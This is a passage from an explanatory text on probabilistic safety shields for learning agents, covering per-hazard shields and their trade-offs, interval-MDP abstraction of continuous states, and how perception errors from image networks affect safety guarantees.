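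A designer can also build one shield for each hazard or component. For three vehicles that the agent must avoid, with 1,000 states each, three separate shields cover 3,000 states in total instead of up to a billion. What is lost is the guarantee for the whole system:

- The risks add up. If each of ten shields keeps the risk from its own hazard below 0.005, the total can still approach 0.05.
- The shields can contradict each other. One may allow only a move to the left and another only a move to the right, and whichever the agent obeys, the other shield's guarantee no longer holds.
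- With several agents, two moves that are safe separately can be dangerous together, for example if two robots enter the same empty space.

To restore the guarantee, the designer must divide the total risk among the shields, ensure that at least one action always satisfies all of them, and design each shield for the other agents' worst-case behavior. Each step makes the shields stricter. The warehouse shield of Jansen and colleagues avoided some of this by covering only the crossings near the exit, but offered no protection elsewhere.

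Heck and colleagues leave continuous and multi-agent settings to separate lines of research.

### Continuous states and images

Position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a model checker for finite MDPs cannot list the states of a real robot. The usual solution is to divide the space into cells and treat each cell as one state. The robot's chance of moving to another cell depends on where it is in the current cell, so the model needs an interval of probabilities for each transition.

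Suppose a robot moves one metre forward, with a uniformly random error of up to half a metre in either direction. Cells are one metre long, and the robot is somewhere in the cell from 3 to 4 metres. It reaches the next cell with probability 0.5 from the start of its cell and with probability 1 from the middle, so the transition's probability interval is 0.5 to 1. An interval MDP built this way gives a lower bound on the best chance of success that also holds for the real-valued position, if the description of the movement is correct. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* lists abstracting such systems among the uses of PRISM's interval models.

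With cells this coarse, the bounds may be too loose to be useful. Smaller cells help, since shifting the starting point by 10 centimetres changes the outcome by only a tenth of the probability. But a model with two coordinates, a direction and a speed, each divided into 100 cells, has $10^8$ states, and cells ten times smaller in every dimension raise this to $10^{12}$. A separate competition compares tools for continuous systems and for hybrid systems, which combine continuous and discrete variables. *ARCH-COMP25 Stochastic Models* (Abate, 2025) names these state spaces as the main difference from QComp, so QComp's results on scale do not carry over.

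Images create far larger state spaces. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has about $10^{17{,}000}$ possible values, too many to list the probability that each image follows another. The finite model must therefore describe the situation the image shows, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The Seaquest shield could read this information directly from the simulator, but a real robot must estimate it from the image, usually with a neural network, and the shield's guarantee then depends on that estimate.

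A modeller can measure how often the network is wrong and add these errors to the model as random events. The results are reliable only if the real errors behave like the modelled ones. Suppose the network misses an obstacle in 3% of images, and the robot crashes if it misses the same obstacle five times in a row. If the errors are independent, this happens with probability $0.03^5$, or about one in 41 million. If glare causes the network to miss the obstacle in all five images, the probability can be as high as 0.03. Both cases have the same measured error rate per image, so the modeller also has to measure how errors in successive images are related.
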